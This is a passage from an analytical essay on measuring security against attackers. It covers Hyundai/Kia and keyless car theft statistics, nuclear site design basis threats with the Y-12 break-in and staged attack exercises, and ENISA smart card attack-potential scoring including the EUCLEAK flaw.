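In the second half of 2023, Hyundai and Kia owners made 11.7 theft claims per 1,000 insured vehicle years (one vehicle year is one car insured for one year). According to IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024), this was more than 11 times the rate in the first half of 2020 and more than eight times the rate for other brands. Vandalism claims rose sixfold over the same period, presumably because many theft attempts failed and left broken windows or damaged steering columns.

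In the institute's statistical model for 2023 and 2024, Hyundai theft claims in the District of Columbia were about 20 times those in Massachusetts, after adjusting for car model, driver age and local vehicle density. The cars had the same weakness in both places, so most of the difference probably comes from how often people tried to steal them.

In February 2023 the two companies began to offer a free software update that stops the car from starting without its key. Owners who got it also received a window sticker to warn off thieves. The Highway Loss Data Institute compared claims for eligible cars with and without the update, adjusting for model, state, driver and month:

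| Type of claim | Cars with the update, compared with eligible cars without it |
|---|---|
| All theft, including parts and contents | 46% lower |
| Theft of the whole car | 52% lower |
| Vandalism | 50% higher |

The update works only if the driver locks the car with the key fob, and IIHS points out that many people use the switch on the door instead. The comparison was also not randomised. Owners who took their car to a dealer for the update may also park more carefully, or may have gone because thieves were active in their street, and the adjustments can't fully remove such differences.

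By December 2024, only about 40% of eligible cars had received the update. Theft claims for all eligible cars, updated or not, had fallen by about 70% from their mid-2023 peak but were still 10 or 11 per 1,000 vehicle years. The companies later agreed to fit a hardware fix to more than 4 million cars. *Hyundai, Kia to Address Theft Vulnerability by Upgrading 4 Million Vehicles* reports that owners have until March 2027 to have it installed.

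### Keyless cars and bought devices

Many newer cars unlock and start when they detect the owner's fob nearby, and thieves can buy electronic equipment that exploits this. Auto Express' *Keyless car theft device being sold online for £20k*, which cites the BBC, gives a price of more than £20,000. That is far too much for a joyrider, but a gang that made £2,000 on each car would recover it after about ten thefts. The buyer needs money and a way to sell stolen cars, but the device removes the need for technical skill.

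The evidence on who uses the equipment is consistent with these costs. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle security research centre, attributes most UK vehicle thefts to organised gangs, according to Insurance Edge's *Thatcham Research welcomes new offences on car theft tech devices* (2026). According to a UK government policy paper, gangs choose models for their resale value or ease of access, or steal them to order. It is less certain how many thefts involve the devices. In NVCRP's *New legislation strengthens action against keyless vehicle theft*, a spokesperson for UK police chiefs says they believe the devices play a part in most recent thefts. Eastern Western's *Ban On Electronic Devices Used For Vehicle Theft Comes Into Force* cites a lower figure from the official crime survey for 2022–23, in which thieves manipulated a remote locking signal in 40% of vehicle thefts.

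The same thing has happened in the United States on a smaller scale. Chevrolet introduced a keyless start on the Camaro sports car in 2016. Theft claims were fairly stable from 2020 to 2022, then rose sharply. According to IIHS's *Camaro ZL1 tops chart of most-stolen vehicles* (2025), claims for the 2016–24 models peaked in March 2024 at 18.3 per 1,000 vehicle years, compared with about 1.3 for the 2010–15 models. As with the Hyundais and Kias, several years of ordinary theft figures had given little indication of what would happen once thieves had a convenient method.

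Despite these episodes, car theft has recently fallen in several countries. The table combines figures from PropertyCasualty360 (2026) for the United States, Bodyshop Magazine's *Nearly 100,000 vehicle thefts reported in a year* and ONS's *Crime in England and Wales* (2026) for England and Wales, and Canadian Auto Dealer's *Auto theft falls 10 per cent across Canada*.

| Place | Period | What is counted | Number | Change from a year earlier |
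|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2025 | Vehicles reported stolen | 659,880 | −23% |
| England and Wales | Year to June 2025 | Vehicles stolen, survey estimate | 96,000 | −4% |
| England and Wales | Year to March 2026 | Vehicle offences recorded by police, a wider category | 312,250 | −11% |
| Canada | January to June 2026 | Private passenger vehicles stolen | 20,759 | −10% |

The survey estimate for England and Wales is still about two-thirds higher than the 58,000 vehicles stolen in 2016–17, when nearly every car on the road would have had an immobiliser.

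The Crime and Policing Act 2026 has since made it an offence in the UK to make, possess, import or supply the equipment, as Auto Express' *Keyless car theft devices outlawed at last* explains, and suspects have to show that they had a lawful reason for having it. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, so it can't have caused the 11% fall in the year to March, unless some thieves gave up in anticipation.

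### Failed attempts and missing attempts

A list of stolen cars includes neither prevented nor deterred thefts, so an analyst needs data on attempts to tell them apart. When a thief tries and fails, the car is often damaged and the owner may make an insurance claim. If the thief decides not to try, there is no trace, so the only sign of deterrence is a fall in the total number of thefts and failed attempts.

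The Hyundai and Kia claims allow a rough separation of deterrence from prevention. In late 2023 the two brands had 11.7 theft claims and 9 vandalism claims per 1,000 vehicle years, or about 77 vandalism claims for every 100 theft claims. If a group of cars without the update had 100 theft claims and 77 vandalism claims, the measured differences imply that the same number of cars with the update would have 54 theft claims and about 115 vandalism claims. Total claims would fall by only about 4%, from 177 to 169. On this estimate, the update worked mainly by prevention, since people attacked updated cars almost as often as the others but failed more often.

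The estimate depends on vandalism claims being a fair measure of failed thefts. Some vandals aren't trying to steal the car, some owners don't claim for minor damage, and a thief who can't start the engine may take a bag from the back seat, which counts as a theft. Nobody has measured the effect of the window stickers separately, because they came with the update, but the estimate still gives some indication of it. If the stickers had turned many thieves away, the total should have dropped by more than 4%.

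Deterrence shows up in the trend over time. The institute's model estimates that Hyundai theft claims in December 2024 were half those of December 2023, for cars with the same update status. Vandalism claims also fell during 2024 for cars with and without the update. Fewer thefts and fewer failed attempts mean fewer attempts overall. The institute thinks the update and growing awareness of it deterred thieves even from cars that didn't have it. If so, the 46% figure understates the update's benefit, since a comparison between two groups of cars can't detect an effect that both groups share. But thieves may also have got bored. Matt Moore of the institute had predicted in 2024 that claims would drop as thieves learned the cars were harder to steal and "the fad gets stale", and the claims data can't separate these two explanations.

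The Dutch study is less informative on this point because the register contains only cars that were successfully stolen. Immobilisers aren't visible from outside, so a thief who hadn't heard of the rule would have tried to hot-wire a protected car and failed. A thief who knew about the rule could have used the number plate, which reveals a car's age in the Netherlands, to guess which cars had immobilisers and avoid them. The 40% fall combines failed attempts and avoided cars in unknown proportions.

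The ban on keyless theft devices doesn't make any car harder to steal, but it makes the equipment more expensive and riskier to obtain. If the ban works, thefts and failed attempts should both fall, whereas better locks from manufacturers should reduce thefts but at first increase failed attempts. The official crime survey covers both attempted and completed thefts, so it could in principle show the difference. A fall in thefts alone would not be enough to show that the ban worked, since the ONS had already reported a 13% fall in vehicle-related theft in the year to June 2025.

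### Whether deterred thieves steal something else

The usual objection to counting deterrence as a benefit is that it may only displace theft. If every deterred thief steals from somebody else, society pays for the safeguard but crime does not fall. Displacement is most plausible when a similar, unprotected target is easy to find, as in 1998, when most cars in any Dutch street lacked an immobiliser.

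Van Ours and Vollaard's figures show that displacement can be large for a time. Their net estimate compares protected cars with unprotected cars before thieves had turned to the unprotected ones, so it describes a country in which every car has an immobiliser. On the converted averages, protected cars have 0.63 times the original theft rate and older cars 1.30 times. If half of all cars have immobilisers, the overall rate is 0.5 × 0.63 + 0.5 × 1.30, or 0.97 times the original, which is only 3% lower. If nine in ten have them, it is 0.70 times the original. These calculations assume that the displacement per older car stays the same, which is unlikely, but Morgan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared countries. According to a summary by Russell Webster, they found that immobilisers had a limited impact at first, as thieves switched to older cars, and that theft dropped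 markedly once most cars had them.

This kind of displacement ends as owners scrap their old cars. It ends sooner for professional thieves, who want fairly new cars to sell and could find none without immobilisers after a few years. Van Ours and Vollaard also checked whether thieves had moved to motorcycles, but motorcycle theft fell throughout the period. They had only anecdotal evidence about burglaries to get car keys, which suggested that a minority of thieves had turned to this method.

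Criminologists have reached a similar conclusion about other safeguards. Van Ours and Vollaard cite a 2009 review by Guerette and Bowers of evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means measures that make particular crimes harder or riskier to commit. They take from it that displacement is often limited when it happens at all, and that the overall effect usually remains favourable. One reason is that somebody who has learned to hot-wire cars doesn't automatically know how to burgle a house or sell stolen motorcycles, and may not want to.

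The American figures also suggest that displacement was not complete. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Hyundais and Kias made up 21% of US vehicle thefts in 2023 and 14% in 2025. Combined with the national totals, this implies that thefts of the two brands fell from roughly 217,000 to 92,000. If those thieves had all moved to other makes, thefts of other makes should have risen by about 125,000, but they fell from roughly 816,000 to 567,000. Car theft was also declining for other reasons, so some displacement could still have occurred, but too little to offset that decline.

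A safeguard can also protect people who don't have it. Van Ours and Vollaard cite work by Ayres and Levitt on hidden car security. Thieves can't tell which cars have it, so they can't avoid it by choosing another car, and stealing any car becomes less profitable on average. A window sticker removes this benefit to other owners because it shows thieves which cars to avoid.

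## Nuclear sites: protection against a specified attacker

Armed assaults on nuclear sites, unlike car thefts, are too rare for counts to be useful. If 50 plants operate for 20 years without an attack, those 1,000 plant-years are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a yearly chance of attack at each plant anywhere from almost zero to 0.3%. The upper figure would mean about one attack on the group every seven years. Regulators can't wait for better statistics, because a single successful attack could spread radioactive material over a large area or give terrorists the material for a bomb.

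They therefore set frequency aside. A regulator writes a detailed description of an attacker, called a *design basis threat*, assumes that this attacker will come, and requires the site's operator to defeat them. In terms of the expected-loss formula, the regulator tries to reduce the share of attackers who succeed, without estimating how many would-be attackers there are or what share of them try.

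### The attacker in the American rule

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil nuclear plants, has had design basis threats in its regulations since 1979. Operators must defend against them "with high assurance", according to *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*. The public text, *Purpose and scope* in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers radiological sabotage, in which attackers damage a plant so that it may release radiation, and the theft of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Power plants must protect against sabotage, and two fuel factories that handle weapons-usable material must protect against both sabotage and theft.

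The attackers are much the same for the two crimes:

| Attribute | What the operator must assume |
|---|---|
| Tactics | Open assault, stealth or deception, by one group or several, through one entry point or several |
| Skill | Good training, including military skills, and enough knowledge to find the right equipment |
| Commitment | "Willing to kill or be killed" |
| Inside help | Somebody who passes on information, disables alarms, opens doors or joins the attack |
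| Weapons | Hand-held automatic weapons with silencers, accurate at long range |
| Equipment | Explosives and incapacitating agents that people can carry, and vehicles for land and water |
| Other threats | An insider, a vehicle bomb on land or water, and a cyber attack |

The NRC keeps the number of attackers and similar details out of the public text, presumably so that a real group can't bring one more person. In the 1990s the number was three, with help from one insider who could supply information but not fight, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The NRC raised the number after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2007 it added attackers who are willing to die and attackers who arrive by water, but not attacks from the air, as World Nuclear News reported in *NRC updates terrorism regulations*.

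The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends the same method in its guidance on physical protection. Each government assesses the threats to its own sites and uses the result to define the attacker that operators design and test their defences against. A site that meets one country's requirement might therefore fail another's.

### Interruption and defeat

A safe's grade indicates how long the safe can delay a burglar, but a nuclear site also needs guards who arrive in time and win the fight. The standard calculation treats these as two steps:

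Effectiveness = chance of interrupting the attackers × chance of defeating them once interrupted

Effectiveness here is the chance that the defenders stop an attack, given that it happens. To interrupt the attackers, guards must reach them before they finish, so someone must detect the attack while the attackers still need more time than the guards take to arrive.

Suppose a site has one sensor, which has a 0.9 chance of detecting intruders when they still need 8 minutes to reach their target and do the damage. The guards arrive in 5 minutes, 3 minutes before the intruders would finish, so the chance of interruption is also 0.9. If the guards then have a 0.8 chance of winning, effectiveness is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72.

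If the sensor is moved to a point where the attackers need only 3 more minutes, it works just as well, but the guards arrive 2 minutes too late. The chance of interruption falls to about zero, and effectiveness falls with it, although the site has the same fences, sensor and guards.

Delay counts only after detection, because undetected attackers can take as long as they like. A fence that takes 20 minutes to cut adds nothing to effectiveness if it stands outside the first sensor. A 3-minute barrier between the badly placed sensor and the target would raise the remaining time to 6 minutes and restore effectiveness to 0.72.

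The formula also shows where extra spending stops helping. A second early sensor that also works 90% of the time, independently of the first, raises the chance of detection to 0.99. Effectiveness rises only to 0.79, and adding more sensors cannot raise it above 0.8, the guards' chance of winning. Analysts repeat the calculation for each route into the site and use the lowest result, since a well-informed attacker would choose that route.

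These figures are quite uncertain. Arrival times vary, and guards set off only after somebody decides that the alarm is real. If an operator in the first example spends 4 minutes deciding whether an animal tripped the sensor, the guards arrive after 9 minutes, which is too late.

### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes and stores uranium for US nuclear weapons. It belongs to the Department of Energy, which oversees its own sites separately from the NRC. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security in fiscal year 2012. At a congressional hearing, the department's inspector general, Gregory Friedman, described Y-12 as the department's Fort Knox (*DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex*, House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2013).

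On the night of 28 July 2012, three peace activists cut through four fences and reached the building that holds the highly enriched uranium. They were Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, and two army veterans, Greg Boertje-Obed, 57, and Michael Walli, 63. The Department of Justice says that they used bolt cutters. They painted slogans, splashed blood, hung banners and struck a corner of the building with small hammers. According to the appeal ruling, *United States of America v. Michael R. Walli*, published by FindLaw, they were unarmed and did about $8,000 of damage. The government shut the site for 15 days to find out what had gone wrong.

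The outermost fence, on a ridge, had no sensors. The other three stood close to the building and did have them. Deputy Energy Secretary Daniel Poneman told the hearing that guards should have been on the spot within a minute or two of the first alarm. The official inquiry, *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), by the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, found that several alarms did go off but that almost everything after them went wrong:

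- A fixed camera that covered the area had been out of order for about six months.
- An officer inside the building checked the alarm with a movable camera, against the rules, and failed to notice the intruders although they appeared in the picture.
- Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside.
- Officers who heard hammering on the wall assumed that it came from maintenance workers.
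- The first guard to arrive took a phone call in his vehicle and noticed the intruders only when they walked up to surrender. He didn't draw his weapon, and he let them wander about and take things out of their backpacks.

Frequent false alarms had made the guards complacent. Repairs had a low priority, and one of the two broken cameras only needed a circuit breaker reset, according to an official at the hearing. Managers had also dropped a planned barrier while the building was under construction. One official told the inquiry that the building's security features made the barrier unnecessary, but others said it was dropped because of its cost. The inspector general concluded that such barriers would have delayed the intruders and might have stopped them.

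Two months earlier, a government assessment had found that Y-12's systems had a high probability of detecting intruders. The inspector general didn't dispute this, but noted that the assessment covered only the alarm system. An alarm helps interrupt an attack only if someone believes it and responds. Inspectors had also reported serious problems in 2008, which the site corrected in 2009. Those problems appear to have returned over the next two years, so an estimate of effectiveness can go out of date even if the attackers do not change.

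Congressman Joe Barton said that only the Lord knew what might have happened if Rice had been a terrorist. The break-in showed that the chance of interruption at the fences was very low, but it gave almost no information about the chance that the guards would defeat an attacker. A trained team could have cut the same fences at least as easily, and would probably have met the same slow response. But the activists never tried to get into the building. Poneman, who had an interest in defending his department, said that "many, many layers" lay between the outermost security fence and the uranium. The break-in tested neither those layers nor the guards' ability to win a fight. Friedman said that some of the site's marksmen might have shot the intruders if they had had a clear view of them.

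### Staged attacks

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests commercial nuclear power plants with mock attacks, called force-on-force exercises, which federal law requires at least once every three years. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how they worked in 2025. Inspectors toured the plant, ran through attacks on a model of it, and used advice from US special forces to write scenarios aimed at its weak points. A mock attack force then tried to reach enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel, while the plant's guards tried to stop it. Electronic equipment replaced live weapons and explosives.

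Of the 33 exercises held in 2025, the NRC rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. It cancelled three others because of bad weather or a government shutdown. In the marginal exercise, the attackers destroyed only part of what they needed to destroy. The NRC has rated between zero and two exercises ineffective each year since 2018.

Two failures in 33 exercises is a rate of 6%. If the exercises were independent and had the same chance of failure, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 20%. Even so, plants do much better than they did in the 1990s. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that mock attackers then achieved a simulated meltdown at 27 of the 57 plants tested. Edwin Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and is a leading critic of the NRC. He agrees that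 performance has improved significantly, and the improvement is more impressive because the specified attacker has become stronger.

A 6% failure rate in exercises applies only to attackers no stronger than the mock force, and it doesn't mean that real attackers would fail 94% of the time. The defenders also know that an exercise is coming, because the plant needs a second guard force to protect it during the exercise. An exercise can show whether alert guards have a workable plan, but the guards at Y-12 failed because they were not alert.

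Guards can also cheat. The inspector general's Y-12 inquiry cites a 2004 report that two guards there had seen computer simulations of four scenarios before a performance test. After the 2012 break-in, an inspector found a copy of a test in a patrol vehicle the day before Y-12's guards were due to take it, according to a later report by the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General.

In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), staff proposed letting operators write the exercise scenarios, subject to NRC approval, and dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective". The staff argued that the labels encouraged a "win or lose" attitude and that simulations and time-outs could distort the results. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Staff Requirements* (2026), issued in April, the commissioners approved both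 changes. They also decided that after the current three-year cycle the NRC should observe one exercise run by the operator instead of running its own. According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), the NRC will phase out its own drills by 2028.

Guards may learn more from an exercise if they aren't afraid of failing it. But outsiders will lose the only published figure for how often the specified attacker wins, and operators will have more influence over a test they would like to pass. The staff paper lists a perceived loss of independence as a drawback.

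### How strong the attacker should be

An operator can meet the requirement and still be unprepared for a stronger attacker, so the choice of attacker matters as much as the test. Lyman argues that industry pressure over costs has influenced that choice. He says plant owners fought the stronger requirements that followed the 2001 attacks, and that the NRC has undone some of them over the past decade. The NRC has never required defences against attack by jets or drones. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014) reports that it did adopt a rule in 2009 requiring plants to have procedures for responding to aircraft threats.

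The NRC has long held that the specified attacker is the largest that a private guard force can reasonably be expected to fight, and that the government is responsible for anything larger. A federal rule from the 1960s relieves plant owners of any duty to protect against attacks by enemies of the United States. It would be odd for an electricity company to run its own air defences. But the NRC's argument is about who should pay and who may use force, and it doesn't make a larger attack less likely or less harmful. If the government takes responsibility for larger threats, somebody has to check that it has a plan for them at each plant.

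The exercises also mix the two questions. The NRC staff plans to adopt an industry-developed scoring system that would limit how many of the specified attacker's advantages a single scenario can combine. The aim is to keep scenarios challenging yet "reasonable for a private security force to defend against". The staff concedes that this could make people think the exercises don't test the full threat. The limit would also make a successful defense weaker evidence that the guards could beat an attacker with all the advantages.

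In June 2026 the NRC proposed a wider revision of its security rules, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). It estimates that the industry would save between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, although part of that would come from changes in areas such as drug testing. In *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the existing rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". The Union of Concerned Scientists replied in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the clear objective was to save reactor owners money. Lyman's most serious objection is that, under the proposal, attackers could cause a meltdown as severe as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 without the NRC counting it as sabotage, as long as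 the projected radiation doses to the public stayed within set limits.

The NRC wants its rules to respond to "credible" risks, but "credible" is about as hard to test as Herley's "sufficiently motivated attacker". Critics can always imagine another attacker, and no number of years without an attack can prove them wrong.

A break-even calculation makes the disagreement more concrete. Suppose that better training raises the guards' chance of winning in the earlier example from 0.8 to 0.9. Effectiveness rises from 0.72 to 0.81, so the attackers' chance of success falls by nine percentage points. If a successful attack would cost $100 billion, the training saves an average of $9 billion per attempted attack. If the training costs $3 million a year, it saves more than it costs when such attackers come to that plant more than once every 3,000 years on average. For a group of 50 similar plants,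 the break-even rate is one attempted attack somewhere in the group every 60 years.

Nobody knows whether attacks are more or less frequent than that, and the record of 1,000 plant-years without an attack can't show which. But whether to expect an attack every 60 years is a more useful question to debate than whether a threat is credible. The calculation still requires specifying an attacker, since the training may make no difference against a group twice the size. It also treats a catastrophe as a sum of money, and many people would pay more than the break-even price to avoid one.

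### Why deterrence gets little credit

Effectiveness is the chance of stopping an attack that has already begun, so it doesn't account for people who decide not to attack. Strong defences probably deter some would-be attackers, but regulators have good reasons not to rely on this.

The attackers specified in the rule are willing to die, so the threat of prison or armed guards does little to deter them. The penalty therefore drops out of the formula for whether an attempt is worthwhile, and the main remaining deterrent is a low chance of success. The activists at Y-12 walked through zones where guards were authorised to kill them. Deterrence is also impossible to measure at nuclear sites. With cars, analysts could check whether thefts and failed attempts fell together, but a nuclear plant that deters one attack in a century has the same record as a plant that nobody ever thought of attacking.

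One known case suggests that deterrence can be fragile. Lyman recounts, from the 9/11 Commission's report, that al-Qaeda considered a nuclear plant near New York as a target for a hijacked aircraft. The plotters decided against it partly because they wrongly thought the airspace around it would be protected. Their mistake helped to protect the plant, but better information could have changed their minds, and they went on to attack other targets.

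## Smart cards: scoring the effort an attack needs

Laboratories that test smart cards look for the easiest attack that works, score the effort it needs, and use the score to state how strong an attacker the card can resist. A nuclear regulator works in the opposite order, first describing an attacker and then checking whether a site can stop them.

A smart card contains a small chip that stores secret keys and uses them to prove that the card is genuine. Bank cards and electronic passports both have one. Anyone who extracts the keys may be able to make a working copy. A thief can attack the card in a private workshop, so noise and guards offer no protection.

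Laboratories test these chips, and payment terminals, under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products. The vendor applies for a certificate, an approved laboratory attacks the product, and a certification body checks the laboratory's work and makes the final decision. The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) publishes the EU's scoring rules in two documents. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* covers bank cards and passports. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* covers equipment with a protective casing, such as payment terminals. Both are February 2025 versions and were not yet legally binding when ENISA published them.

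Testing a new card chip to the highest level should take about three person-months. If an attack would take longer than the laboratory can spend, the evaluators do enough of it to show that it would work and estimate the effort the rest would take. The score therefore reflects the effort the whole attack needs, which can be more than the laboratory spent.

### The factors and their points

ENISA calls the total score the *attack potential*. Each factor gets points twice, once for the effort of finding the attack and once for the effort of repeating it on another copy of the product. The table gives the points for the four factors that cards and terminals share.

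| Factor and level | Card: finding | Card: repeating | Terminal: finding | Terminal: repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time:** under an hour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Up to a day | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Up to a week | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Up to a month | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| More than a month | 5 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| More than four months (exceptional) | 6 | 10 | – | – |
| **Expertise:** layman | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proficient | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
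| Expert | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Experts in several fields | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| **Knowledge of the product:** public | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restricted | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sensitive | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Critical | 6 | 5 | – | – |
| Critical+ | 9 | Not practical | – | – |
| **Equipment:** none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Specialised | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Bespoke | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Several bespoke types | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

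A proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure and adjust the settings as a manual describes, while an expert can invent a new attack or adapt a published one. For cards, the developer gives restricted information to other companies under a non-disclosure agreement, while only a few individuals at the developer know critical+ information. Card equipment is standard if it costs up to €10,000 to buy, specialised up to €200,000 and bespoke above that.

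The rules for access differ more. An attack may destroy several cards before it succeeds, so evaluators count how many it needs. Fewer than 10 cards earn no points, fewer than 30 earn 1 point for finding the attack and 2 for repeating it, fewer than 100 earn 2 and 4, and more than 100 earn 3 and 6. Laboratories may also use special cards with some protections switched off or with keys they already know. An attack that needs these special cards earns up to 9 extra points for finding it, based on how closely the developer guards them.

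For terminals, a sample without its final software scores 1 point in each column, a working sample without real payment keys scores 2, and a fully operational sample scores 4. Evaluators multiply these points by a factor that rises from 1.5 for two samples to 5 for more than ten. They also score the *window of opportunity*, which is how long the attacker needs access to the terminal at the risk of being noticed. Access without that risk scores 0. Less than an hour scores 1 point in each column, less than a day scores 2 and 3, and a week or more scores 4 and 5.

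The laboratory then adds everything up:

| Attackers the product can resist | Total for a card | Total for a terminal |
|---|---|---|
| No rating | 0–15 | 0–13.5 |
| Basic | 16–20 | 14–15.5 |
| Enhanced-Basic | 21–24 | 16–24.5 |
| Moderate | 25–30 | 25–34.5 |
| High | 31 or more | 35 or more |

A card certified at the highest level can therefore have known attacks against it, provided that the cheapest of them scores at least 31.

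### Finding an attack and repeating it

The smart card industry added a distinction between finding an attack and repeating it to the general Common Criteria method, because companies that rely on certificates need it to manage their risks. A bank may issue millions of identical cards. If attacking each card takes an expert several weeks, the bank can probably absorb the losses, but it may have to replace every card if the first successful attack makes all later ones easy.

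The finding score, which ENISA calls *identification*, covers the work of creating the attack and showing that it succeeds. This work produces a script that describes each step and names the equipment. The repeating score, *exploitation*, covers the work of a different attacker who uses the script on another copy of the product. This attacker doesn't have to search for the weak point, so the repeat often needs less time and skill. If every card contains the same master key, the script can include that key, and the exploitation score is zero.

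How long an attack can take and still be useful depends on what the card protects. If the bank cancels a lost card within days, a thief gains nothing from extracting its keys after a week. A key that works throughout the system may still be useful after a year. When an attack can't finish in time to be useful, evaluators mark it "not practical" and rate the card's resistance to it as High.

When a script is published, the finding score changes, because the certification body sets a date after which the time and expertise that went into developing the attack no longer earn points. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020), an earlier version of the rules, calls an attack "mature" once it reaches this stage. The repeating score doesn't automatically change, because the evaluators assumed from the start that other attackers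 would have the script. ENISA describes this assumption as a worst case, since rival criminal gangs may keep a profitable method to themselves.

The score for repeating an attack can still fall later if somebody improves the script or builds a cheaper tool. According to ENISA's terminal rules, attackers normally need expertise to use equipment well, but not when others have made easy-to-use tools and distributed them freely. The videos about Kias and Hyundais similarly reduced the expertise car thieves needed.

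### An invented attack, scored three times

Suppose experts in two fields spend three months attacking a card. They use 20 samples, specialised equipment and a design document that the developer shares only under a non-disclosure agreement. Another expert could repeat the attack in three weeks using their script and the same equipment.

Some time later, the certification body decides the method is mature. Somebody then publishes simpler instructions and software that runs on €500 of equipment, so a layman can now copy a card in an afternoon. Each cell below gives the points for finding the attack plus the points for repeating it.

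| Factor | Specialist team finds the attack | Method is mature | Layman follows published instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 + 6 | 0 + 6 | 0 + 3 |
| Expertise | 7 + 4 | 0 + 4 | 0 + 0 |
| Knowledge | 2 + 0 | 2 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Samples | 1 + 0 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Equipment | 3 + 4 | 3 + 4 | 1 + 2 |
| Total | 18 + 14 = 32 | 6 + 14 = 20 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Resistance | High | Basic | No rating |

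The card is the same in all three columns, but it passes at the highest level in the first and earns no rating in the last. The bank's risk doesn't follow the score exactly. The drop from 32 to 20 comes from a decision about how to count past work, and an expert with the script still needs three weeks for each card, so can copy about 17 a year. The drop from 20 to 6 matters far more to the bank, because one layman can now copy a card every afternoon and there are many more laymen than experts.

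### A flaw that about 80 evaluations missed

The German company Infineon makes security chips for other firms' products. One was in the YubiKey 5, a small device people use to log in to online accounts. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that an attacker with physical access to the device could extract an account's secret key by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions, and so copy the device for that account. Roche estimated that the flaw had existed for 14 years and gone unnoticed in about 80 evaluations at the two highest levels of testing.

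Roche puts the cost of his equipment at about €10,000, including the computer. He also used an oscilloscope that added about €30,000, but he is confident that the cheaper setup would have been enough. The project lasted two years with long pauses, and he gave it up at one point. He worked out the method on a similar card that was cheap and easy to buy, and on which he could choose the keys himself. Once the YubiKey's case was open, the attack took a few minutes of measurements and about 24 hours of computing. He thinks more engineering work would bring the computing below an hour.

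On ENISA's card table, these figures come to very roughly 22 to 27 points. Finding the attack took more than a month (5), an expert (5) and specialised equipment (3), and working out that the other card could serve as a stand-in might add 2. Repeating it takes about a day (3 or 4), a proficient person or an expert (2 or 4) and specialised equipment (4). A laboratory might well choose different values, but even 27 is below the 31 points required for High.

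Yubico switched to its own cryptographic software in May 2024 but can't update the devices it sold before then. Infineon had a working fix by July. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some certified products needed new certificates because they met the criteria only with updated software. One of these, a security chip for computers, received its new certificate on 2 October, a month after Roche published, according to a notice from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, 2024). In the conference talk *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2025) listed fixed software for Infineon's newer chip families but none for the oldest family, which includes the YubiKey's chip.

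Roche nevertheless advised people to keep using their YubiKeys. The devices mainly protect against phishing, in which a remote criminal tricks someone into revealing a password. His attack requires the device and often the owner's password. Someone who stopped using the device because it can be cloned would be more vulnerable to phishing.

*Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security firm NCC Group later tried to repeat Roche's published attack in two weeks. The team built its own probe because it had no time to obtain a commercial one. It captured the signal that Roche had found, but ran out of time before it could recover a key. Roche's paper had saved the team most of two years of work, but the attack was still difficult for professionals to repeat.

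### What a single total hides

Adding points treats the factors as interchangeable. On the card table, repeating an attack scores 6 points if it takes up to a week with standard equipment (4 + 2), and also 6 if it takes under an hour with bespoke equipment (0 + 6). A student could manage the first but not the second, because the bespoke equipment costs more than €200,000. A rich gang in a hurry would prefer the second. The resistance units for safes have a similar weakness.

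Adding the two columns together can mislead even more. Suppose all the cards in a system share a master key. Extracting it takes more than a month (5), experts in several fields (7), critical+ information (9), more than 100 cards (3) and several bespoke machines (7). That makes 31 points, enough for High, although nobody has to repeat the work once the first team releases the key. A bank that sees only the total can't tell this system from one in which every card takes weeks to copy.

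ENISA adds the columns because finding an attack and repeating it together make up the complete attack. That is right for the first criminal, who has to do both, but not for those who come later. The rules limit some of the odd results. An attack that needs bespoke equipment should lead to a rating of at least Moderate, whatever the other points. Evaluators also have to justify each value in writing, and the developer can challenge it before the certification body decides.

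### Old scores and paying customers

A second criticism is that scores soon go out of date as public knowledge of attacks grows. Ruiz Gualda (2009), an evaluator, said in a talk titled *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch* that the real world was "two steps in front" of the laboratories. He thought laboratories could do well with products used in restricted places, where attackers lack access and information, but would struggle to keep up with attacks on products that anyone can buy and take apart. He said real attackers have unlimited resources, which is an exaggeration for the reasons Herley gives, but there are many of them and they have no deadline.

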